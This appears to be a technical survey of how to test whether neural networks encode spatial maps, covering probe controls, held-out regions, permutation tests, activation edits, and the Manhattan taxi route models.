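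Activations from a single walk also resemble each other because they share most of their context. If an untrained network averages perpendicular embeddings of length 1 and no token repeats, its activations after 20 and 21 tokens are 0.05 apart, and those after 20 and 30 tokens are 0.13 apart. The activations after two unrelated walks of 20 tokens are 0.32 apart. An agent cannot get far in a few steps, so a distance probe applied within one walk would show that nearby places have nearby activations even in this untrained network.

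*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) scored how clearly cosine similarity identifies neighbouring positions in a sequence. In an untrained transformer, the score was 0.39 for the token embeddings and at least 0.84 in every layer from the first attention layer on. Distance probes should therefore compare activations from different walks.

The choice of environment can also rule out counting. If the agent turns instead of moving in compass directions, the sequences FORWARD, LEFT, FORWARD and FORWARD, FORWARD, LEFT contain the same moves but end in different places, so a network has to use the order of the moves to track position. Yun and colleagues left the first step out of their probing data because one of their models received the starting state as input, which a probe could have read directly.

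### Places that their neighbours give away

A network that represents only which places are adjacent can score well on a test with randomly held-out places. For example, a network could code place 1 of a nine-place corridor as 1100000000, place 2 as 0110000000, and so on up to place 9. Neighbours share a 1 and all other pairs are equally far apart, so the code contains nothing about the corridor beyond each place's immediate neighbours.

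We leave out each place in turn and fit a linear probe to the other eight, with almost no penalty on the weights. The probe predicts places 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 exactly. Its predictions are off by half a cell for places 3 and 7, and by 2.5 cells for each of the two ends. R² over all nine places is 0.78. The probe has joined the neighbours into a chain, using the coordinates the researcher supplied for the other places.

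The probe fails to predict the positions of held-out places when a whole region is missing from the fit. If it is fitted only on places 1 to 5, it predicts positions 4, 3, 3 and 3 for places 6, 7, 8 and 9. Place 6 shares a feature with place 5, which shifts its prediction slightly in the right direction. Places 7, 8 and 9 have only features that never occurred in the fit, so the probe predicts the mean position of the training places, which is 3.

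Many published scores come from random splits. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) examined a model trained on images of an agent in an arena with two rooms joined by a door. A ridge probe fitted on 80% of 4,000 frames predicted the agent's position in the remaining frames with an R² of 0.998. Because the test frames were scattered among the training frames, overlapping local features could in principle have given a high score even without a linear layout. Fitting the probe in one room and testing it in the other would distinguish between these two explanations.

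Consecutive activations from a walk are so similar that they should go together into either the training set or the test set, even when the goal is to test the probe on new visits to familiar places.

The held-out group can be a category instead of a region. To check whether a language model has one direction for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of natural landmarks, Gurnee and Tegmark held out entire types of place. For their largest model, the proximity error on the world map rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 (0.5 is chance). In a maze, a researcher could fit the probe on corridor cells and test it on junctions.

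A probe can fail on a held-out region even when the network has a layout, because the layout may be curved. Training on neighbours can arrange a 20-cell corridor along a cosine, with the cells near each end squeezed together. A linear probe fitted on the middle ten cells would then place the end cells about 2.8 cells too close to the centre. Their order would still be right, so it helps to report the order of predictions in the held-out region as well as R².

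### Probes that memorise a map

A probe with enough weights can learn the coordinates of familiar places one by one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability with a control task. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe could solve the task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

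A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on real tags could easily come from memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

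For a map, the control task gives each place the coordinates of another place, chosen at random, and keeps them the same over all visits. Suppose there are n places and their activations vary along p independent directions. A linear probe without a penalty then fits a shuffled coordinate with an average R² of

p / (n − 1)

The table applies this to the column coordinate on the 3 by 3 grid, with every place included in the fit. The last column of the table gives results for shuffling whole columns of the map instead of single cells.

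| Activation for column x, row y | R², real map | R², cells shuffled | R², columns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2x + 1, x + y) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A separate direction for each column and each row | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Nine perpendicular vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three codes give perfect probe scores on the real map. When the control shuffles individual cells, the perpendicular vectors have a selectivity of 0, but the code with separate directions still has a selectivity of 0.50, even though it contains no information about the order of the columns. Shuffling whole columns reveals that this information is missing. A control task should therefore keep the kind of structure that the researcher suspects the probe is using.

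The formula also shows that control tasks stop being useful on small grids. With 768 numbers per activation, a probe could fit any map of 16 places, so selectivity could be 0 even if the network had a perfect layout. On 10,000 places, the shuffled R² would be at most about 0.08. Held-out places are the better test on small grids. Control tasks add nothing to that test, since no probe can predict random coordinates for a place it has not seen.

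Researchers have criticised control tasks on similar grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag creates a task that is unlike language and that a pure memoriser solves best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The table supports this doubt, since the same probe memorises far more from perpendicular vectors than from two coordinates.

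*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises probes that need a complicated rule or many examples, and it does not require searching for a suitably restricted probe. It suits maps because a probe can fit a linear layout from only three places but needs nearly all of them to fit a shuffled map.

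Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers, or between trained and untrained networks. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings, but its selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Probes on spatial data could similarly rely on recognising place names, so two layers with equal R² may differ in how much the probe had to memorise.

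A probe can also exploit the number of steps taken so far. On an open grid, the average squared distance from the start equals the number of moves. For walks of 1 to 20 moves, the step number alone predicts squared distance with an R² of 0.20. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem, in which the probed property was more common early in a chain of reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position in the chain. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still outperformed it by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 AUC in two language models. The equivalent control for walks is to shuffle coordinates only among activations with the same step number.

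### Layouts in simple co-occurrence counts

Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2 with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on model size. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name, used the same regression method and the same training and test places, and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59.

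Llama-2 clearly predicts coordinates better than word vectors such as GloVe, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted the country averages from both the predicted and true coordinates. The correlations between them were then only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and 0.06 and 0.05 in GloVe.

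The Llama-2 correlations understate how much local order the model's activations contain, because the probe was fitted to reduce errors across the whole world. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the country and fitted a new probe, whose correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53.

Averaged word vectors also cannot distinguish places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors trained on Wikipedia, with one vector for each place. These had an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places, and a median error of 2,448 km, against 758 km. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. These scores pool the predictions for all the continents because coordinates vary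 little within one continent, which can make its own R² misleading.

Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding, even of held-out places, cannot by itself distinguish a model of the world from word associations, and does not conclude that language models lack world models. The Wikipedia vectors had an unfair advantage, because they were already matched to the correct places and their training text was also the source of the place names. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims concern larger models. The comparison also omits evidence from interventions.

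All of these models learned from text, where co-occurrence is only an indirect clue to location, because places in the same country also share a language, a currency and institutions. In a walk that lists places, two consecutive names are places that are directly connected. A layout computed from such pairs is a layout of the space itself, so the objection that a network "only" learned co-occurrence is weaker. The objection still matters for claims about what the network computes, because later layers may simply pass on a map already in the embeddings.

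For transition data, three baselines can determine whether the map comes from the probe or the data. One is to probe the token embeddings, before any attention. If places keep the same names across walks and the embeddings score as well as the middle layers, the layout is stored in the embedding table. This baseline is unnecessary when names change with every walk.

For a second baseline, which needs no network, the researcher counts how often each pair of places occurs within a few steps of each other and uses each place's row of counts as its vector. These vectors should have as many dimensions as the activations, because a probe can fit more closely when its input has more dimensions. Barenholtz matched them by reducing the activations to 300 dimensions, which lowered Llama-2's R² only to 0.86 and 0.87. If the data contain only actions, there are no place names to count, so the closest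 equivalent is the list of move counts.

The third baseline is a network trained on scrambled walks. Shuffling tokens across the entire corpus removes the information about which places are connected. Shuffling only within each walk is a much weaker control, because a walk of four moves contains only places at most four steps apart, so the network can still learn which places are close together.

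A small study posted on a forum in 2026 shuffled tokens across the corpus for walks through London, Manhattan and Boston. Nonlinear probes predicted which cell of a coarse grid each street location was in. Training on real walks raised the probes' accuracy by 0.51 to 0.55 over untrained networks, while training on shuffled walks raised it by only 0.01, so the order of the walks mattered. But when the author transplanted activations between walks, about 0.74 of the total improvement of 0.94 was present at the token embeddings, so most of the layout seems to come from co-occurrence. The networks were small, with at most 13 million parameters, and the probes treated the cells as unrelated classes. The test also held out individual locations instead of regions, so the probes could have relied on neighbours.

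In grid data, a formula that predicts the column from the legal moves alone is the counterpart of the country predictor. Researchers can subtract the average for each set of legal moves, as Barenholtz did for countries, and check whether the remaining predictions are still in the right order. On a 4 by 4 grid, this would test whether the probe can distinguish the four central cells from one another.

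### Shuffling places instead of pairs

A distance probe needs a significance test that accounts for the dependence between pairs. Suppose 99 of the 100 places on a 10 by 10 grid have perpendicular activations of equal length. The remaining place, next to a corner, has a much longer activation, perhaps because its name is an unusual token. These activations contain no layout. But the unusual place's activation is far from all the others, and because the place is near a corner, it is farther than average from the other places on the grid. As a result, the Pearson correlation between activation distance and city-block distance is 0.07.

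The correlation of 0.07 depends on a single unusual place, yet if we shuffle the 4,950 distances as though they were independent, fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 gives a correlation this high. The permutation test by place instead applies a random reordering π to the places and compares the activation distance D between π(i) and π(j) with the map distance between i and j. This keeps the table of activation distances intact and moves the unusual activation to a random cell. The correlation is at least 0.07 when that activation lands on any of 12 of the 100 cells (the corners and the cells next to them along the edges), so the p-value is 0.12.

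Barenholtz applied the same principle in a different test, assigning whole word vectors to the wrong places. The shuffle can also exchange activations only among places with the same legal moves, such as the 64 interior cells of a 10 by 10 grid, which allow all four moves. This tests whether distances reflect the map beyond what the legal moves explain.

A low p-value shows only that activation distances and map distances are related. An untrained network's averaged activations would often pass this test too, so a study still has to compare the size of the correlation with the untrained-network control.

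### Accurate positions with wrong transitions

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether a network correctly predicts what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined this limitation in systems that turn observations into activations and predict how actions change those activations. They tested three systems (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple control problems, including CartPole, where a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it. They explicitly left spatial maps out of their analysis, so the study is more relevant to the method than to any result about maps.

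The shuffled-target control is a nonlinear probe that receives the true physical state but is trained on randomly shuffled labels, then tested on the correct ones. Since shuffling removes the relationship between state and label, this probe can do little better than predict a typical value. Its error is set to 100%, and the probes on the networks' activations are scored relative to it. Unlike a control task, it does not measure memorisation, because the probe is never tested on the shuffled labels and does not use the networks' activations.

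On this scale, position errors were mostly between 0% and 7%, and velocity errors between 3% and 22%. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one image instead of three, their velocity error rose to about 130%, as expected, because a single image does not show motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider held out entire episodes, so the low errors did not come from neighbouring frames.

They then had each system predict its own activations several steps ahead, using only the actions, and compared these predictions with the activations produced by the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. LeWM, trained on images, had a position error of just over 1% on CartPole but could not swing up the pole. They concluded that none of the three systems solved its tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

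An artificial example separates the two abilities completely. It used the true state as the activation, so a linear probe had an R² of 1 by construction. Adding noise to the predicted transitions lowered the reward but left R² at 1. A second version scrambled the state with a nonlinear but reversible function. Linear probes then did poorly even without noise, while nonlinear probes still had an R² of 1.

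A probe that reads the correct position at place e does not show that the model combines e with the move EAST to reach place f. To test for this, a researcher can fit a probe at the action token to predict the next place, then test it on combinations of place and move left out of the fit.

### A checklist for spatial probes

- Fit the same probe to several untrained networks, and choose the best layer in the same way as for the trained one.
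- Compare walks of equal length, and check how much the step number and the move counts predict on their own.
- Keep each walk entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.
- Hold out each region in turn, pool the predictions, and report their order as well as R².
- If the probe is tested on familiar places, refit it to maps with shuffled cells and with shuffled rows or columns.
- Probe the token embeddings, co-occurrence vectors from the same walks, and a network trained on a shuffled corpus.
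- Compare the result with a predictor that uses only legal moves, and report what remains among places that share them.
- For distance probes, use activations from different walks and compute significance by shuffling places.
- Test next-place predictions separately from current position.

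## Interventions that test whether the model uses the encoded layout

A probe can pass every control and still recover a position that the network never uses. Suppose an activation on the 3 by 3 grid contains six numbers: the column, the row, and one number per direction, which is 1 if that move is legal and 0 otherwise. A linear probe recovers the column and row exactly, but if the later layers predict the next move from the last four numbers alone, changing the column and row has no effect on the predictions.

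Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the general case, in which one part of a network's internal state contains the world model and the rest of the network uses only the other part. They consider this a practical risk, because a linear function of a long activation vector can easily pick out some simple property that the network does not use. They call a world model causal if it affects some part of the output, and causally complete if it determines all of the output. On a trip to a destination, position could be causal because it determines which moves are legal, but it could not be causally complete because the choice among those moves also depends on the destination.

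### Adding, removing and swapping

In an intervention, the researcher edits an activation while the network is running and lets the later layers continue from the edited version. If the network uses the encoded position, its predictions should change to suit the new one. To move the agent, the researcher adds the mean-difference direction of the new place and subtracts that of the old one:

h′ = h + a·u(new) − b·u(old)

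Here u(v) is the average activation at place v minus the average over all places, and a and b set the strength of the edit. Beckmann and colleagues used this formula to relocate the agent in the Manhattan taxi model. With a = b = 1, the edit replaces the typical activation at the old place with the typical activation at the new one. It doesn't change anything specific to the current walk, such as the number of steps so far.

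Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives the formula for a direction d of length 1 and an average activation μ:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

Mean ablation along a probe direction d sets every activation to the average value along d. On the 3 by 3 grid, ablating both the column and row directions therefore moves the agent's encoded position to the centre. A network that uses these coordinates should then predict all four moves everywhere. That result would be more informative than a general drop in accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause.

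In a swap, the researcher runs the network on a second walk that ends somewhere else and copies an activation from that run into the first run. The copied activation is realistic, but it carries over everything else about the second walk. A swap at the last layer reproduces the second run's prediction exactly, whether or not the network has a map. A narrower version replaces only the directions that encode the property of interest. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) did this in a transformer trained on interacting agents, swapping the part of the activation that encoded what the sequence so far implies about one agent's hidden state. The edited network predicted the next token of the alternative sequence almost as well as the unedited network predicted the next token of its own sequence. Partial swaps gave intermediate predictions.

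### Measuring success

The edit should have a specific expected effect on the predicted moves. For example, changing an agent's encoded position from f, on the right-hand side of the 3 by 3 grid, to d, on the left-hand side of the same row, should make EAST likely and remove WEST from the predicted moves, while NORTH and SOUTH stay possible. Changing the position between two central cells of a 4 by 4 grid would be a poor test, because both cells allow all four moves. A useful score is the share of trials in which the top prediction is a possible move from the new position but not from the old one, compared with the same share without the edit.

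Any large enough edit can change a prediction, so researchers repeat the test with random directions scaled to the same length. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), edits meant to reverse models' answers about where objects were in photographs succeeded in a median of 64.6% of cases. Random vectors of the same length also reversed some answers, and the average advantage of the real edits over chance was 43.6%.

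Random directions are a lenient control. If a layout occupies two of an activation's 768 dimensions, only about 5% of a random vector's length typically falls within them, so the edit hardly changes the agent's encoded position. A stricter control uses the direction for a real place other than the intended one. If that edit also produces the moves expected at the intended place, the effect has little to do with location.

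An edit that improves performance is harder to dismiss as damage. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, two language models trained on ordinary text rather than on moves. It used a probe's gradients to shift the activations for city names so that the probe's predicted locations became either more or less accurate. When the locations became more accurate, a classifier applied to the last layer got better at naming each city's country, and the model got better at predicting the next word when it was geographical. Both got worse when the locations became less accurate. However, location and country are closely related, so the edits may have added information about the country directly.

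### Reading directions and steering directions

A linear probe's weights can be used to read a coordinate from an activation, but they don't show how the activation changes when that coordinate changes. In the earlier example, the place in column x and row y has the activation h = (2x + 1, x + y), and the probe's weights for the column are (½, 0). The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by one column is to add (2, 0). At d, this changes the activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the activation of b, so the edit moves the agent one cell north as well as the intended one cell east. Adding (2, 1), the difference between the average activations at d and e, moves the agent to e.

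A curved layout may have no single steering direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives the example of a quantity t encoded as (t, cos t, sin t), which traces a helix. A probe can read t perfectly from the first number. But adding π to that number at t = 0 gives (π, 1, 0), while the network's own activation for t = π would be (π, −1, 0). A later layer that relies on the second number would be unaffected by the edit.

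### Moving to a place or along an axis

The formula with u(new) and u(old) tests whether the network uses a record of the agent's current place, not whether it uses coordinates. If nine places have nine perpendicular vectors, replacing e's vector with f's can work perfectly even though the vectors do not encode the layout.

To test a coordinate axis, a researcher can estimate the average change in activation for one step east, using only pairs of places that do not include f, and add it to the activation at e, the place one step west of f. If h = (2x + 1, x + y), every step east adds (2, 1), so the result is exactly the activation of f. If each place instead has its own vector, perpendicular to all the others, the estimated step has no component along f's vector, and the edit fails. The edit therefore tests whether the axis generalizes to f, much as held-out places test whether a coordinate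 probe generalizes.

### When an edit has no effect

A failed edit is weak evidence that the network does not use its map, because the same information may exist elsewhere, for example at an earlier token that later layers can still attend to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also point out that a transformer may read and update its world model at several layers, so an edit may have to cover several layers to be effective.

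An edit may also be made at too late a layer to change the output. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) swapped spatial states in language models that were following movement instructions. The swaps changed the answers most at layers 14 to 18 and had little effect at the final layers. In the Manhattan model, the best layer for reading was 18, but the best layer for editing was 11.

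Finally, the edited activation may be one that the network never produces. If a network arranges places in a ring, the midpoint between two opposite places is the empty centre of the ring, and training does not determine how later layers respond to it. Very strong edits have the same problem. They can also make a test succeed misleadingly by changing the prediction through a route that ordinary activations do not use.

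### Opening and closing passages in a maze

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, edited individual connections in a transformer's internal representation of a maze. Each training example listed the maze's connections, separated by semicolons, and then gave a shortest path, the same format that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used. The network therefore received the maze's structure and had to use it to find a path, whereas a network trained on transitions has to infer the structure from moves.

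The researchers studied two six-layer transformers, Stan and Terry, which had about 19 million parameters each and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer copied information about two connected cells into the semicolon after them. To find the directions that encoded each connection, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then used decision trees to identify which of these directions, or features, indicated each connection. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not by itself change the models' behaviour, so the reconstructions were a sound basis for edits.

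To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They tested 200 examples per connection and counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as though the connection had been added or removed. Adding connections worked better than removing them. They suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than that it is absent. The design may also have contributed, because an added connection appeared at every semicolon, while a removed one was still spelled out in the prompt and available to later layers.

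The model Terry had a single feature for each connection. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one that was active for all connections. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed because moving along a probe's direction would also have disturbed the shared feature.

Stan also failed on prompts that listed more connections than its training prompts did. This made every removal test on Stan fail, because each prompt included an extra connection for the edit to cancel. Yet adding a connection directly to Stan's activations worked in 35% of cases, even though adding the same connection to the prompt would have made the model fail. Stan's difficulty was therefore at least partly in processing longer prompts, rather than in planning a path through a maze with more passages.

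These edits are good evidence that the models use a record of which cells are connected. They do not test whether the models use coordinates or distances, because a model that stored only a table of connections would respond to the edits in the same way.

### Edits in two game simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that learn to simulate Atari games so that a game-playing system can practise inside the simulation. IRIS turns each screen image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which generates the next image by removing noise step by step. Both learn from images that already show the positions of the ball and paddle, whereas pure transition data contain no such images.

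Zhang fitted ridge probes to activations from 10,000 frames per game. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, probes reached an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, while probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network scored below zero. Probes on IRIS's image tokenizer already reached 0.83, so the transformer added little. A probe on raw pixels recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.999, so the nearly perfect score inside the networks is uninformative.

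Zhang added α·w to the activations at layer 5 of IRIS, where w is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Zhang did not edit DIAMOND's activations. The effect was measured as the KL divergence between IRIS's predictions before and after the edit, which is 0 if they are identical and grows the more they differ. The correlation between the size of α and the KL divergence was 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

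That correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems. For small edits along almost any direction that affects the output, KL divergence grows with α². If the values of α are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same result, and Zhang reports no test with random directions.

The effects were also small. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, whereas replacing the image token that covers the score and part of the bricks gave a value above 1. A more convincing test would shift the encoded ball to the right by a known distance and check whether the ball in the predicted image moves by the same amount. Zhang acknowledges that shifting activations along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

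### Distance and rotation in robot control

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* studied MolmoBot, whose training data resemble transitions even less. The model receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings, and produces a short series of arm movements. It receives no record of its earlier actions, so it cannot work out a position by adding up its moves.

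The researchers tested whether MolmoBot encodes near and far distances separately by fitting one probe to states less than 15 cm from the target and another to states 15 to 70 cm away. They then repeatedly erased the directions one probe used and measured how well distance could still be decoded in each range. Erasing 32 far-range directions lowered the far-range R² from 0.84 to almost zero, but the near-range R² was still 0.71. Erasing near-range directions had the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that one direction cannot combine the range needed to approach an object with the precision needed to grasp it.

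This procedure edits activations but tests only what a probe can read afterwards. It shows that the two codes are largely separate, but not that the robot uses either of them. Testing whether it does would require erasing the far-range directions while the arm is moving and checking whether its approach gets worse.

They did test behaviour for the rotation of the robot's wrist. The model's activations for this rotation trace an open arc, so they trained a small network to convert the activations to positions on a circle, rotated these by 20° or 40°, and converted them back. The wrist then turned the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for every degree of the edit. When they kept the edit in place throughout, the wrist turned back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the angle of the edit. The edit had changed the model's estimate of the wrist's angle, so the model turned the wrist to correct an error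 that did not exist.

If an edit shifts a goal-seeking agent's encoded position to the east of its goal, the agent should head west. A researcher who expected it to move in the direction of the edit would wrongly record a failure.

In MolmoBot, a probe could also read information at a layer where editing it had no particular effect. In the part of the model that processes images and text, the probe could predict how far the gripper would open, with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20, and its accuracy stayed high in later layers. But by layer 28, edits optimised to reverse the gripper's command succeeded no more often than control edits. The part that produces movements reads from the image-and-text part at every layer, so an edit at layer 28 leaves many copies in earlier layers unchanged.

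### A grid learned from the prompt

*ICLR* also tested whether a language model trained on ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the layout that forms in its activations during a walk in the prompt. The researchers computed the first two principal components of the words' average activations and replaced the current word's values on them with another word's average values. An edit succeeded if the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. They tried 1,000 prompts and moved the current word to every other place on the map.

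| Edit | Square grid | Ring | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components | 57% | 61% | 30% |
| Three components | 68% | 77% | 42% |
| No change | 17% | 20% | 7% |
| Random vector | 16% | 17% | 6% |

The score without a real edit is above zero because some places share neighbours. On a 4 by 4 grid, a model that always names a neighbour of the old place would be right about 14% of the time. The real edits scored far higher, although the researchers call the experiment preliminary and conclude only that the components have "some" causal role. Two coordinates are enough to identify every place on a square grid. The gain from a third component therefore suggests either that the later layers use information beyond the two coordinates, or that the two-component edit produced an activation that did not quite match any real place.

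The edit also copied the coordinates of a word that the walk had visited, so the later layers could have used them only as a label for that word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post, offers an explanation that does not involve a map. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that carry out the copying shortcut by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it. Disabling these heads made the model substantially worse at the task. If an edit made "apple" resemble "sand", the same heads could look up what had followed "sand", and the edit would succeed without the model using the grid's layout.

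Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared the two explanations by giving the same model walks on a 4 by 4 grid and on a ring of 16 words. They scored how strongly its predictions favoured the current word's neighbours on the grid over its neighbours on the ring. Copying the last word's activation at a late layer from a grid prompt into a ring prompt transferred almost all of this preference. At that layer, the activation already contains most of the finished prediction, so this is weak evidence for a map.

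The steering experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues is more informative. They subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added five times this difference to the activations in new ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the gap between the two preferences, and subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. Random vectors of equal length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels. The model therefore seems to use some information about which kind of graph it is in. But adding the difference was much less effective for connections that had not appeared in the prompt, which is where a map should help most. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with a representation of the overall structure.

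*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested whether models can use such a layout for a later task. It calls a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the response to a given context, and inert otherwise. The researchers gave four open-weight models (three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2) walks on square grids and pairs of neighbouring words from lines. When the walk was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few formatting tokens later, they often failed. Longer walks did not help. The layout in their activations was about equally good in both cases, so its quality does not explain the difference.

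In a second task, the model received the walk followed by examples of a rule, such as naming the word two cells below a given word, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was mostly poor, reaching about 40% on the 4 by 4 grid both for that rule and for a rule that moved only one cell. Picking any neighbour seen in the walk would have scored about 30% on the one-cell rule.

The models could often learn the rule itself. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some scored above 75% on the 4 by 4 grid. But the layout was less accurate in the activations for the example words than in those for the same words during the walk.

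Four reasoning models from 2025, two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, did better on lines, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt included the coordinates.

The researchers suggest that making the layout available to earlier layers may help. A layer can attend only to what earlier layers have computed at previous tokens. If the layout forms in late layers during the walk, early layers cannot use it when the model reaches the question.

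## Probes and route errors in the Manhattan taxi models

Researchers have applied most of these methods to one group of networks, trained on routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues built the networks and concluded from the routes the networks generated that none had learned a coherent street map. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of one of these networks and reported finding a detailed, accurate map. The two findings are compatible because a network can store a good map and still track its position on that map incorrectly.

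### Three kinds of routes

Vafa and colleagues started with New York taxi records from 2014, which give only the start and end of each ride, so the researchers generated the routes themselves. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. Each street has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the direction of every move and an end token, but not the intersections in between.

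One training set contains 2.9 million shortest paths between the endpoints of real rides. Another contains 31 million shortest paths computed after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic. The largest contains 91 million random walks of up to about 100 moves, each from a random starting point. These walks don't use the taxi records, and the "destination" is just where the walk ended. The network trained on plain shortest paths has 12 layers and 89 million parameters, while the other two networks each have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

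All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A linear classifier on the last layer correctly identified the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

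### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treat different routes to the same place alike. On the 3 by 3 grid, with origin a and destination i, EAST then SOUTH and SOUTH then EAST both lead to e, so every legal continuation of one route is also legal after the other. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one route and checked the probability the network gave each token after the other route. A pair of routes passes if every token in all 30 continuations has a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

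Distinction concerns routes that lead to different places. For example, EAST, EAST leads to c, where the agent cannot go farther east, but after EAST, SOUTH it can. Distinction recall is the share of continuations allowed by the map after only one of the routes that the network also accepts after only that route. Distinction precision is the share of continuations accepted by the network after only one of the routes that the map also allows after only that route. Longer continuations matter because many intersections have the same legal next moves and differ only in the moves that can follow.

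The table also includes a detour test, in which each step had a fixed probability that a random legal move would replace the network's choice.

| Training routes | Linear classifier, current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
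| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk network is the best of the three, but it failed the compression test for half the states. When the detours were the network's least likely legal moves instead of random ones, only 51% of its routes were valid at the 75% detour rate.

Compression is a strict test because a single token below the threshold fails a pair. Thirty continuations of 60 moves contain 1,800 tokens, so if one token in 2,000 fell below the threshold, independently of the others, only 41% of pairs would pass. The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network's compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.79 with 0.01%. At 0.01%, its distinction scores were still 1.00 and 0.97, a much more favourable result than the headline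 figure of 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network then accepted too many illegal continuations.

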